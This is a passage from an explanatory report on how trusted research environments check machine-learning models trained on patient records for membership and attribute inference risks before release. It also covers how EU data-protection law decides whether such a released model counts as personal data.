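The researchers chose each model's settings for the best results on patients outside the training data, so the random forest was not carelessly overfitted. The review by Jebreel and colleagues leaves out random forests because it covers only neural networks. But the 93.53% overstates what an attacker could do, because comparing 100 models with 100 others can reveal a very small change. If training on a patient's record shifted the score by half a standard deviation, the comparison would normally detect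 it, but an attacker would see a model trained on the record outscore one trained without it only 64% of the time.

The effect on later records means that some signs of membership survive even when an attacker holds a different record of the same person, such as a more recent electrocardiogram. The signal is rare and weak in the emergency-department data, so this is more a possibility than a demonstrated attack.

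Germany's breast-screening programme uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the women it now screens, many of whom will return every few years. Knolle and colleagues did not test that model. If it had the same bias, radiologists could avoid the problem by not using it on women whose scans were in the training data. But removing names from the scans to protect privacy also makes the women hard to identify.

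## How data holders decide whether to release a model

Attack results vary so much between models that a data holder has to judge each request separately. The procedure below follows DARE UK's 2022 recommendations for trusted research environments. In this invented example, researchers want to predict heart disease from 20 facts about each patient. They plan to train a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, on the records of 5,000 patients. They then plan to publish the model so that other hospitals can use it.

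### Before training starts

Staff and researchers first choose how to protect the training data. They can make sure that the model reveals little about it, so that anyone may have a copy of the model, or they can leave the model unchanged and control who queries it. DARE UK calls these approaches model disclosure controls and model query controls, and allows projects to combine them. The researchers describe their choice in their applications to the ethics and data-governance committees.

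These researchers want to publish the model, so the model itself has to be safe. Staff set aside the records of another 1,000 patients, which the researchers never see. They also require the researchers to submit the complete training code, their own accuracy figures and a description of every input with the finished model. Staff need the description so that their attack programs can build valid queries. If three columns stand for "never smoked", "used to smoke" and "smokes", a program that changed one column at a time would produce queries about patients who both smoke and have never smoked.

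HIC, the Dundee facility whose director led the DARE UK project, also asks researchers to explain their plans at the start in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*. This can keep them from wasting work on training a model, such as a support vector machine, that cannot leave the facility because it stores patients' records.

### File size, code and file type

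When the request arrives, staff run the model on the set-aside patients to check the accuracy the researchers reported, then check the size of the file. A table of 5,000 patients with 20 values each takes up about 800 kilobytes at eight bytes per value. A logistic regression on the same data has 21 parameters and needs less than one kilobyte. If the file for that regression is 900 kilobytes, it almost certainly contains the patients' data. DARE UK notes that R, a popular statistics program, saves the training data with logistic regression models by default.

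File size is a poor guide to whether a random forest contains training records. A forest with 300 trees of 400 leaves each has about 240,000 splits and leaves. At 40 bytes each, they take up nearly ten megabytes, about twelve times the size of the data, although the file need not contain any records. DARE UK wants researchers to justify any file about as large as the data, and they could justify this one by its number of splits and leaves.

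Staff then read the training code. They look for steps that store data in the model, and check that the code does what the researchers say, adds no records, and treats all patients the same way. For example, a malicious researcher could copy one patient's record 500 times so that the model memorises it, and an accomplice could later recover it by querying the published model. Finally, staff accept only common file types that they can open and inspect.

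A dishonest researcher could still edit the forest by hand after training and hide patients' data in its cutoffs. Staff can detect this only if they know what the model looked like when training ended.

### Limits on risky settings

DARE UK's team wrote "safe wrappers" to replace the standard training functions. They work like the originals but also check the researcher's settings against limits that the facility keeps in one file. In DARE UK's example file, every leaf must hold at least five patients, and each tree in a forest must train on its own random sample of the patients. Smith and colleagues point out that the software the wrappers extend allows leaves with a single patient by default.

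Researchers may override a warning, but the wrapper then notifies the staff. It also saves a copy of the model as soon as training ends and compares it with the version submitted for release. DARE UK reproduces the report on a random forest that a researcher trained with unsafe settings, which the researcher then edited to look safe. The minimum number of patients per leaf had changed from 2 to 10 since training, and the report recommends against release.

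The example file appears to contain a mistake in its rule for support vector machines with added noise. It requires an epsilon of at least 10, but a lower epsilon gives more protection, so the rule should set a maximum instead. At an epsilon of 10, the guarantee allows one record to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000. A facility that copied this rule would reject the safest models and accept models with no meaningful guarantee.

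### An attacker who already knows the answers

Staff next run DARE UK's worst-case membership attack on the forest. They feed the training records and the set-aside records to the forest, then train a second random forest on half of the outputs, each labelled with whether its record was in the training data, to predict membership for the rest.

DARE UK prefers the worst-case test, even though no outsider could run it, because a realistic attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. An attacker may have trained shadow models on poorly chosen data or guessed the wrong settings, and the next attacker may guess better. The worst-case test doesn't depend on such guesses. It also takes little computation, since it trains one small attack model, while LiRA trains dozens of shadow models.

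The worst-case attack applies one rule to everybody, so it can miss unusual patients whom LiRA would catch, such as the 41-year-old non-smoker with heart disease. Smith and colleagues therefore go too far in calling its result an even stronger upper bound than that of an idealised attacker who can retrain the model without the record in question. For this reason, the wrapper's report also includes the results of LiRA and a worst-case attribute attack.

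### What a million experiments found

DARE UK's team compared the worst-case test with three more realistic attacks in 1,066,950 experiments on public tables of health data. It split each dataset into three equal parts, one to train the target model, one for the attacker's shadow model and one for testing, and repeated the split five times. The team targeted seven types of model, including decision trees, random forests, logistic regression and support vector machines, and tried between 12 and 3,840 models with different settings for each type.

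| Attack | What the attacker learns from |
|---|---|
| Worst case | The target's own answers, with true membership marked |
| Salem 1 | A shadow model trained on real records from the same source |
| Salem-synth | A shadow model trained on synthetic records based on the target's data |
| Salem 2 | A shadow model trained on unrelated breast-cancer records |

The three realistic attacks are named after the researcher who devised them. Even in these attacks, the attacker is well informed and knows the target model's type and settings.

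DARE UK reported results only for target models that predicted well, with an AUC of at least 0.75 and at least 75% of patients correctly classified in each outcome group. The worst-case test's higher average estimates therefore do not come from badly overfitted models that nobody would use. The test often found a risk that Salem 1 missed, and the reverse hardly ever happened.

The team then found that staff could not skip the attack even if they had tested the same settings before, because many random forest settings had an attack AUC of 0.5 on one dataset and 1.0 on another. Other settings were risky on every dataset, and some were risky on none.

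Most of the million experiments vary the settings, divisions of the data and attacks on a few datasets, all of them health tables, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. It does show that a setting can be safe on one dataset and dangerous on another, because one clear case is enough to prove that. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Why the ranking of settings carries over

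In *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*, Preen and Smith report a result that seems to contradict this. They trained decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models (which build each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones) on six datasets, and ran LiRA with 100 shadow models against each. They ranked the settings by attack AUC and compared the rankings across datasets.

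They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. If no two settings tie, (1 + τ) / 2 is the share of pairs of settings ranked in the same order on both datasets.

| Model | Average τ | Lowest and highest τ | Pairs in the same order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.64 | 0.45–0.81 | 82% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 0.51–0.88 | 86% |
| XGBoost | 0.67 | 0.48–0.84 | 84% |

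If deep trees are riskier than shallow ones for one group of patients, they will probably be riskier for another. But the level of risk differed widely between datasets. The attack AUC for the riskiest random forests was close to 1 on a set of intensive-care records and only about 0.63 on mammography data. For single decision trees on the mammography data, it stayed below 0.52.

An invented example shows how both findings can hold.

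| Settings | Attack AUC, dataset A | Attack AUC, dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow trees, large leaves | 0.500 | 0.52 |
| Shallow trees, small leaves | 0.505 | 0.61 |
| Deep trees, large leaves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Deep trees, small leaves | 0.515 | 0.98 |

The order is the same in both columns, so τ is 1. But deep trees with small leaves would have seemed safe to someone who tested them only on dataset A, and on dataset B they expose nearly everyone. The settings determine how closely a model can fit individual records, while the amount of individual detail it could fit depends on the data, including the size of the dataset and the number of unusual patients.

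Preen and Smith turned the rankings into rules that researchers can apply before training. They fitted a small decision tree to the results from one dataset to predict which settings would be among the riskiest fifth, and tested it on the other five. Its average accuracy was 91% for decision-tree models, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. Labelling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so these figures slightly overstate how well the rules work. Of the settings that the rules classified as high-risk, 68% to 92% were in the riskiest fifth, depending on the model and dataset.

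According to the rules, risk rises with deeper trees, more trees and smaller leaves, and when each tree in a forest trains on all the patients instead of a random sample. This supports both limits in DARE UK's example file. Avoiding the riskiest settings reduced predictive performance only slightly. With random forests on the "sick" dataset, it lowered the best AUC for the prediction task by 0.005 and the highest attack AUC by 0.13. With decision trees on heart-failure patients' records, it lowered predictive AUC by 0.0011. The accuracy of XGBoost models on new records was only weakly related to risk (τ = 0.27), but the gap between their accuracy on training records and on new ones was strongly related (τ = 0.80).

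The rules cannot settle a release request, because "riskiest fifth" is a relative label. Even the riskiest decision tree trained on the mammography data leaked almost nothing, while a forest trained on the intensive-care data may be highly vulnerable to attack even if it falls outside the riskiest fifth.

In 2022, DARE UK's team trained models to predict from a random forest's settings whether the forest would be vulnerable to membership attacks. A model trained on one set of hospital records and tested on another was 88% accurate and found 87% of the vulnerable forests. Using it would save researchers many failed requests, but it would also wrongly pass about one vulnerable forest in eight.

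### Three quick checks on the finished model

After the settings are chosen and before a full attack is run, staff can run Preen and Smith's three checks, which are adapted from the rules for tables and regressions. The table applies them to the forest and to a small alternative, both trained on 5,000 patients. The figures are invented. The limits in the first column follow from the 5,000 records and a minimum count of 10, and the first row counts two numbers for each split and one for each leaf.

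| Check | One tree with 8 leaves | Forest of 300 trees with 400 leaves each |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (limit 4,990) | 22 | 359,400 |
| Smallest group with the same output (minimum 10) | 140 | 1 |
| Lowest probability for any outcome (minimum 0.2%) | 3% | 0% |

The small tree passes all three checks and the forest fails all three. In Preen and Smith's experiments, a model like this forest was almost certain to be vulnerable to LiRA, so staff could return it to the researchers without running the attack. Staff need to look further at models that the combined rule does not flag, because LiRA had some success against 65% to 80% of them, depending on the measure. Part of that success must be luck, since random guessing will sometimes identify a few members.

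The combined rule misses so many models partly because it flags only those that fail all three checks. A forest with 70 parameters per patient passes if its outputs are moderate and shared by many patients. Using the group-size check alone hardly helped, since LiRA still had some success against 47% to 71% of the models that passed it.

The checks also look only at the finished model, so they can miss a membership leak, which is a difference between models trained with and without a given record. Suppose the forest gives the 41-year-old a 60% chance of heart disease and gives 12 other patients the same figure. The group is large enough and the probability is far enough from 0 or 1 that the forest passes both checks for this patient. But if the forest had never trained on the 41-year-old's record, it would have given that patient 20%, while the other 12 would have received 60% in any case.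 The checks miss this difference because it doesn't appear in the finished model's output.

Two newer measures, which also need no shadow models, come closer to capturing what the checks miss. Dodd and colleagues' count of badly predicted non-members would help staff decide whether to run LiRA on a model, and Dorseuil and colleagues' risk score would help them decide which patients to examine. Neither can replace LiRA for this forest, because the evidence for the first comes mainly from image classifiers and the second needs the last layer of a neural network.

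### SACRO-ML today

SACRO-ML, free software that began as the DARE UK team's wrappers and attacks, now includes most of these steps. It offers the wrappers, LiRA, the quantile regression attack that needs no shadow models, an attribute inference attack and the quick structural checks, and it summarises the results in a readable report. It works with models from the Python libraries scikit-learn and PyTorch. Staff can run some of the attacks on a model written in another language if they have a file of its predicted probabilities.

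SACRO-ML has changed since DARE UK recommended it. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of sacro-ml*, a copy of the project's release notes, records that the developers removed the TensorFlow wrappers that made researchers train neural networks with differential privacy. The next version added support for PyTorch, and a later one extended LiRA to colour images. Version 1.4.3, from January 2026, added accuracy-based measures to the structural checks. A facility that follows the 2022 paper exactly will therefore look for a TensorFlow wrapper that has been removed.

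The person running the software still has to choose the number of shadow models, supply set-aside records that resemble the training data, and recognise when an attack has failed because of a mistake in the set-up. DARE UK thinks a few days of training might be enough for someone with wide experience of machine learning, but probably not for anyone else.

### Who decides, and on what basis

A member of staff compares the report on the forest with thresholds that the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the records, agreed to when it approved the project. DARE UK does not give numerical values for these thresholds and says that no single AUC marks the point at which an attack becomes a problem.

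If the random forest fails the disclosure check, the researchers can retrain it with larger leaves and fewer trees, choose another type of model, or ask for it to be hosted on a controlled server. Each new attempt takes staff time, for which DARE UK expects facilities to charge. If the model passes, the facility records the release in a public register of data uses and stores a copy of the data and code so that it can investigate later problems. Makers of medical devices may have to keep such material for 15 years. A licence forbids users to attack the model, which gives the facility a claim against users who breach the licence but does not stop attacks that go unnoticed.

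Staff cannot give every request this much attention. For ordinary statistics, DARE UK cites a division of requests into "runners", which need only a simple approval, "repeaters", which need a brief look from a person, and "strangers", which need an expert. The expected shares are roughly 90%, 9% and 1%. DARE UK leaves open whether any models can be runners, or whether staff should treat all models as strangers until they have more experience. It also suggests that facilities share a pool of experts, since requests to release models are much rarer than those for tables.

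The RELEASE-AI framework, which some of the same researchers first presented in September 2025, divides a project into six phases (design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release) and assigns responsibilities in each. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 28 statements, each assigned to a role such as researcher or output checker and ranked as something that person must, should or could do. To match the effort to the risk, the framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do, so a public model trained on HIV patients' data would need more checking than a model of waiting times that only one hospital can query.

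The same team's poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), groups models by the kind of output they produce instead of the algorithm that trained them. Once staff and researchers agree on a model's group, they know which checks to run. For models that store training records, the team suggests either anonymising the records before training and removing stored ones where possible, or letting only trusted users query the model. For other groups, including the one our forest belongs to, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks. The framework organises this work and assigns responsibility for it, but the risk estimate for such a model is only as reliable as the simulated attacks.

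### Limiting queries instead of changing the model

A facility can also keep the model on a server and let people query it. This avoids the loss of accuracy from adding noise or using a simpler model, and it stops attacks that need full access, such as reading the patient records stored in a support vector machine. DARE UK suggests accepting queries only from certain networks, such as that of NHS Scotland, limiting how many each user can send in a given time, and keeping a log in which repeated, nearly identical queries would stand out. It also wants an outside party to try to break these controls. It has less confidence in software that contains the model and counts the queries, because users can take the software apart.

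DARE UK holds that under such controls, the answers users receive can count as anonymous. That is hard to accept as a general statement, because many of the attacks in its own paper require only the ability to query the model. The table shows how many queries some attacks need for one person, and how a limit of 100 queries a day would affect them.

| Attack | Queries per person | Under a limit of 100 a day |
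|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency checking an applicant | 1 | Works, for 100 applicants a day |
| LiRA | 1, once the shadow models exist | Works, for 100 people a day |
| Guessing the politician's weight and blood pressure | 20 | Works, for 5 people a day |
| Label-only attack with 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 | Takes 10 days |

A daily limit on queries hinders an attacker who wants to copy the model or check thousands of people, but not one who wants to check a single person, such as a neighbour. Users can also pool their allowances, a risk DARE UK acknowledges.

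Rules about what users may ask protect individuals better. DARE UK mentions accepting only queries linked to real patients. A doctor could then query a patient's actual record but could not submit 20 invented versions of the politician's record to see which scores highest, so the attribute inference attack would fail. Membership inference would still be possible, because it needs only the real record. But a doctor who can open that record already knows the diagnosis and would learn only that the patient was in the study.

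Hosting a model on a server and letting others only query it makes the model harder for them to use. Other hospitals depend on the server, somebody has to pay for it, and outside scientists cannot inspect the model. As a compromise for research use, Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* proposes keeping the model inside the facility and having other researchers apply for access to it as they would for data. They can then check and reuse the model under the same supervision as its developers. This arrangement does not help a hospital that needs predictions on its wards. DARE UK says that it did not study query controls in detail and that facilities should apply its advice on them with caution.

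### Several models from the same patients

All these checks examine one model at a time, but facilities often let many projects use the same records. DARE UK gives the example of two models trained on the same patients, one predicting heart attacks and the other lung cancer. Comparing their predictions may reveal something that neither would alone, a risk that DARE UK's project did not investigate. Preen and Smith cite research showing that attacks improve when attackers can combine several versions of a model, and consider this a particular concern for trusted research environments.

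Updating a released model can reveal who was added to its training data. Suppose a hospital publishes a random forest that predicts heart disease in January and a new version in June, after adding 50 patients. For most people, the predicted chance of heart disease changes by a point or two, but for one 41-year-old it rises from 20% to 60%. An attacker needs no shadow models to see that this patient probably joined the data, since the January version shows what a model trained without them would predict. Each version might have passed every disclosure test on its own. The same comparison could expose someone who withdraws from a study, if the hospital deletes their record, retrains the model and publishes the result.

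The disclosure risk from models released for different purposes can also add up. Suppose each model gives the attacker a weak signal, with members scoring on average half a standard deviation higher than they would as non-members. If the random errors in the models were independent, averaging the signals from k models would separate the two cases by 0.5 × √k standard deviations.

| Models trained on the patient | Separation (standard deviations) | Members caught at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
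|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1.6 | 6.6% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 20% |

The real increase would be smaller, because models trained on the same patients tend to make the same errors. It would also be smaller for patients whose records went into only some of the models. But if a facility approves 20 models that each expose almost no patients, the 20 together may still expose a noticeable share of them.

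Staff could extend the worst-case test to cover this by giving the attack model each patient's outputs from the new model and every model already released, with true membership marked. The facility would need to keep the old models and know which patients' data trained each one. Storing a snapshot of each released model's data and code, as DARE UK recommends, would provide this.

Models that never leave the facility can also affect disclosure risk. DARE UK describes researchers who use a differentially private method to train fifty models and release the one that most resembles a model trained without noise. Although each model satisfies the guarantee, the procedure as a whole does not, because the researchers used the unprotected data to choose. In the hospital example, the true count of smokers is 57, and the noise is zero one time in three. If someone generated fifty noisy counts and published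 the one closest to the truth, it would be exactly 57 in all but about one case in 600 million. DARE UK therefore wants staff to choose the random seed, the number that determines the noise, without knowing how well the resulting model performs.

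## When data-protection law treats a released model as personal data

A facility can set its own thresholds for attacks, but it cannot choose whether data-protection law covers the model it releases. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, so if a published model counts as personal data, a hospital needs a legal basis for publishing it and other hospitals need one for using it. If the model counts as anonymous, the GDPR does not cover the model itself, but it still covers the details that doctors enter into it about their own patients.

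### Who counts as identifiable

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. Recital 26, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, says that anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by another person. The cost of a method, the time it takes and the technology available at the time all matter. The EU's Court of Justice disregards a method if the likelihood of identification is insignificant because the method is impossible, illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

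Identifying someone does not require a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, defines identification in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as distinguishing a person from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits.

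### The EDPB's opinion on models

In 2024 the Irish data-protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that it does not always. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, so authorities have to judge each model separately. Some models can never be anonymous, such as a speech generator trained on one person's recordings to imitate their voice.

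Other models count as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using reasonably likely means could

- extract personal data about people in the training data from the model itself, including by statistical inference; or
- obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The likelihood must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person whose record was used to train the model. A model that exposes ten unusual patients fails even if the other 990 are safe. This standard is closer to the statisticians' rule about single cells than to a test of average success, though "insignificant" does not mean zero. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider direct access to the model and unintended disclosure, so a hospital that offers only queries still has to consider the risk that someone steals the model file.

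The opinion lists evidence that authorities may consider, including whether the developers limited the personal data they used, took precautions against overfitting or trained with differential privacy. Authorities can also compare the amount of training data with the number of parameters, much as Preen and Smith's structural check does. The EDPB's examples of attack tests include membership and attribute inference, reconstruction of records, and attempts to make a model repeat its training data. Withstanding these tests shows only that a model resists the attacks the testers tried.

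No item on the list is conclusive, and the EDPB sets no numerical thresholds. Documentation matters a great deal, including records of who tested the model, when and how. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the protective measures were effective, it may conclude that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has shown a leak. A facility that keeps its code and attack reports, as DARE UK recommends, would already have much of this evidence.

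### A ruling about a failed bank

The opinion left open how far a model's status as personal data can depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice addressed that question for ordinary data in *EDPS v SRB*, which arose from the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. While deciding, it passed pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, to a third party. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed to inform the people concerned.

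The General Court annulled the supervisor's decision, but the Court of Justice of the EU set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025 (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, whether pseudonymised data are personal depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people in the data. The SRB's duty to inform those people did not depend on the recipient, because it arose when the SRB collected the data, which were personal data in its own hands.

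By the same reasoning, a model could be personal data for the hospital that trained it and anonymous for a user who has no realistic way to attack it. The ruling was less of a change for Britain, where many of the field's research facilities are. Mondaq's *It's nothing personal* describes it as closer to the approach the UK's Information Commissioner already took.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It said it wanted to take account of the court's rulings, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that the amendment relied on a single element of the SRB ruling and would narrow the concept of personal data, as Osborne Clarke's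 *Digital Regulation* reports.

Member states sided with the objectors. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position they agreed in October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition, Tar (2026) reports in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. Member states, through the Council of the EU, must still negotiate the final text with the Parliament and the Commission. As of late 2026 the definition is therefore unchanged, and the idea that whether something is personal data depends on who holds it rests on the court's rulings.

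### The draft guidelines and the member gap

Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October. Once final, they will replace the regulators' 2014 opinion, which named the three risks that Anonymeter measures. The draft turns those risks into criteria, under which data are safely anonymous if they contain no unique record, nobody can link them to other data about the same person, and they allow no "specific and meaningful" inference.

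Inference, the last criterion, matters most for models because an attacker can query one with what they know about a patient and learn something new about them. An inference is specific if it concerns an identifiable person. To also be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, rely on the data under examination, and not be available from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

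To test whether an inference relies on someone's data, the EDPB suggests producing the release twice, once from the full data and once after removing everything about that person. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population. Differential privacy limits the difference between the same two releases, and the member gap estimates the average difference using other people as the comparison group. The EDPB's test removes all of a person's data rather than one row, so it would remove all five visits of a patient who went to hospital five times. On a broad reading of what "relates" to a person, it might also remove a sister's genetic record.

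The guidelines treat inferences about outsiders the same way DARE UK does. In one example, a bank learns from anonymised loan records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant is a high risk. The loan records do not become personal data, because the applicant was never in them, but the conclusion about the applicant is personal data, so the GDPR applies to what the bank does with it. The same would be true of an employer's prediction that an applicant has depression. The law thus protects predictive privacy, at least in part, by regulating whoever makes the prediction instead of the model they use.

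The guidelines are stricter than the member gap about groups whose members all give the same answer. If a manager learns that the whole team answered a survey and nobody rated the company culture above 3 out of 5, the EDPB treats this as information about each member. The tree branch of asbestos-exposed smokers who all had lung disease is a similar case, although its member gap was not significant.

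### Passing one test and failing another

The table applies the EDPB's criteria to four invented models that anybody can download.

| Model | Attribute risk ratio | Differential privacy | Likely legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heart-disease formula, fitted to 5,000 patients without noise | about 1 | no guarantee | anonymous |
| A model that has memorised 10 unusual patients out of 1,000 | 1.01 | no guarantee | personal data, if an attacker can tell who they are |
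| A model on which an attack is 2 points more accurate for every training patient | 1.03 | no guarantee | probably anonymous |
| A neural network with an epsilon of 8 per hospital visit | about 1 | guaranteed | depends on further tests |

The condition in the second row comes from a salary example in the guidelines. Someone uses an organisation's data to infer what each employee earns, but gets only one salary right and cannot tell whose it is. The EDPB does not count this as a violation, because the attacker cannot act on the result. If the attacker could tell whose salary it was, exposing that one person would be a violation.

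A differential privacy guarantee may be too weak to settle whether a model is personal data. In the last row, an epsilon of 8 rules out little, and a patient with five visits has even less protection. By contrast, the formula has no finite epsilon, but its five parameters, fitted to thousands of people, give an attacker almost no useful information.

DARE UK's worst-case attack resembles what the guidelines call the "simplified approach", in which the controller ignores differences between attackers. Data that pass all three criteria under this approach are safely anonymous. Data that fail may still be anonymous for the people who will actually hold them, and the controller can then examine what each of those people knows and can do. A model that fails the worst-case attack is therefore not necessarily personal data, since no outsider could run that attack. The attack can also miss unusual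 patients, so a model that passes is not necessarily anonymous.

The EDPB does not consider time and cost a major obstacle to most existing attack techniques, and it expects AI agents to reduce both. This gives little support to Jebreel and colleagues' argument, based on the same legal test, that attacks cost too much.

### A hospital model, first as a service and then as a download

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patients and holds out another 10,000. Staff test whether an attacker could infer which of three bands a patient's drinking falls into. The attack is right for 6,200 training patients and 6,000 held-out ones. A gap of 2 percentage points would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries, and the attribute risk ratio is 1.03, so the model is disclosive by DARE UK's threshold.

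The legal question depends on how the gap is spread across patients. If every patient's drinking became 2 percentage points easier to guess, hardly anyone could treat a patient differently as a result. Staff therefore separate the attack's most confident guesses from the rest.

| | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with confidence above 95% | 400 | 20 |
| Correct among these | 392 (98%) | 12 (60%) |
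| Correct among all other answers | 5,808 of 9,600 (60.5%) | 5,988 of 9,980 (60%) |

About three quarters of the gap comes from the 400 training patients with confident answers, and an attacker can use the high confidence to decide which answers to believe. A confident answer is right 98% of the time for an attacker who knows that the patient was in the training data, but only about two thirds of the time for one who checks strangers, of whom one in 100 was in the data. The hospital cannot plan only for attackers who check strangers, because the EDPB's list of possible attackers includes partners, colleagues, neighbours and unethical companies.

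The hospital first keeps the model on its own server, where doctors at two partner hospitals can query it about patients they are treating. The attack needs three versions of each record, one per drinking band, but the server accepts only real records. Under the guidelines, if security is adequate, access counts as a reasonably likely means only for authorised users. The hospital would still have to consider leaks. It could not rely on a contract forbidding the doctors to attack the model, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal prohibition and accepts it only as a supplement to technical measures.

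With good controls, the hospital could reasonably conclude that the service reveals no personal data about the training patients to the partner doctors. The hospital itself should still treat the model as personal data, because it has both the model file and the patients' records. If a cloud company runs the server on the hospital's instructions, the company must do the same, because the hospital's perspective applies to anyone who processes data on its behalf.

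A year later the hospital wants to offer the model as a download. Its earlier conclusion depended on who could query the model and what they could ask, so it no longer helps. Anyone with the file can try all three drinking bands for as many people as they like. The guidelines treat a whole dataset as personal data if some of the people in it are identifiable and nobody handles their data separately. Nobody can separate 400 patients' data from the model's parameters, so the whole model would probably count as personal data.

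If a model released by a hospital counts as personal data, the hospital would need both a legal basis for publishing information about its patients' health and one of the GDPR's exemptions for health data. Other hospitals that download the model would also become controllers. The European Data Protection Board expects them to check that the developer trained the model lawfully.

The hospital could instead retrain the model with stricter settings and repeat the tests until the group of confident, correct answers disappears. It could still call the new model anonymous if a gap of half a point remained, spread thinly over all the patients, even if a large enough test found that gap statistically significant. But the EDPB warns that re-identification usually becomes easier with time, and that data become personal again once its likelihood is no longer insignificant. If someone publishes a better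 attack, the hospital can withdraw the model from its server, but it cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.
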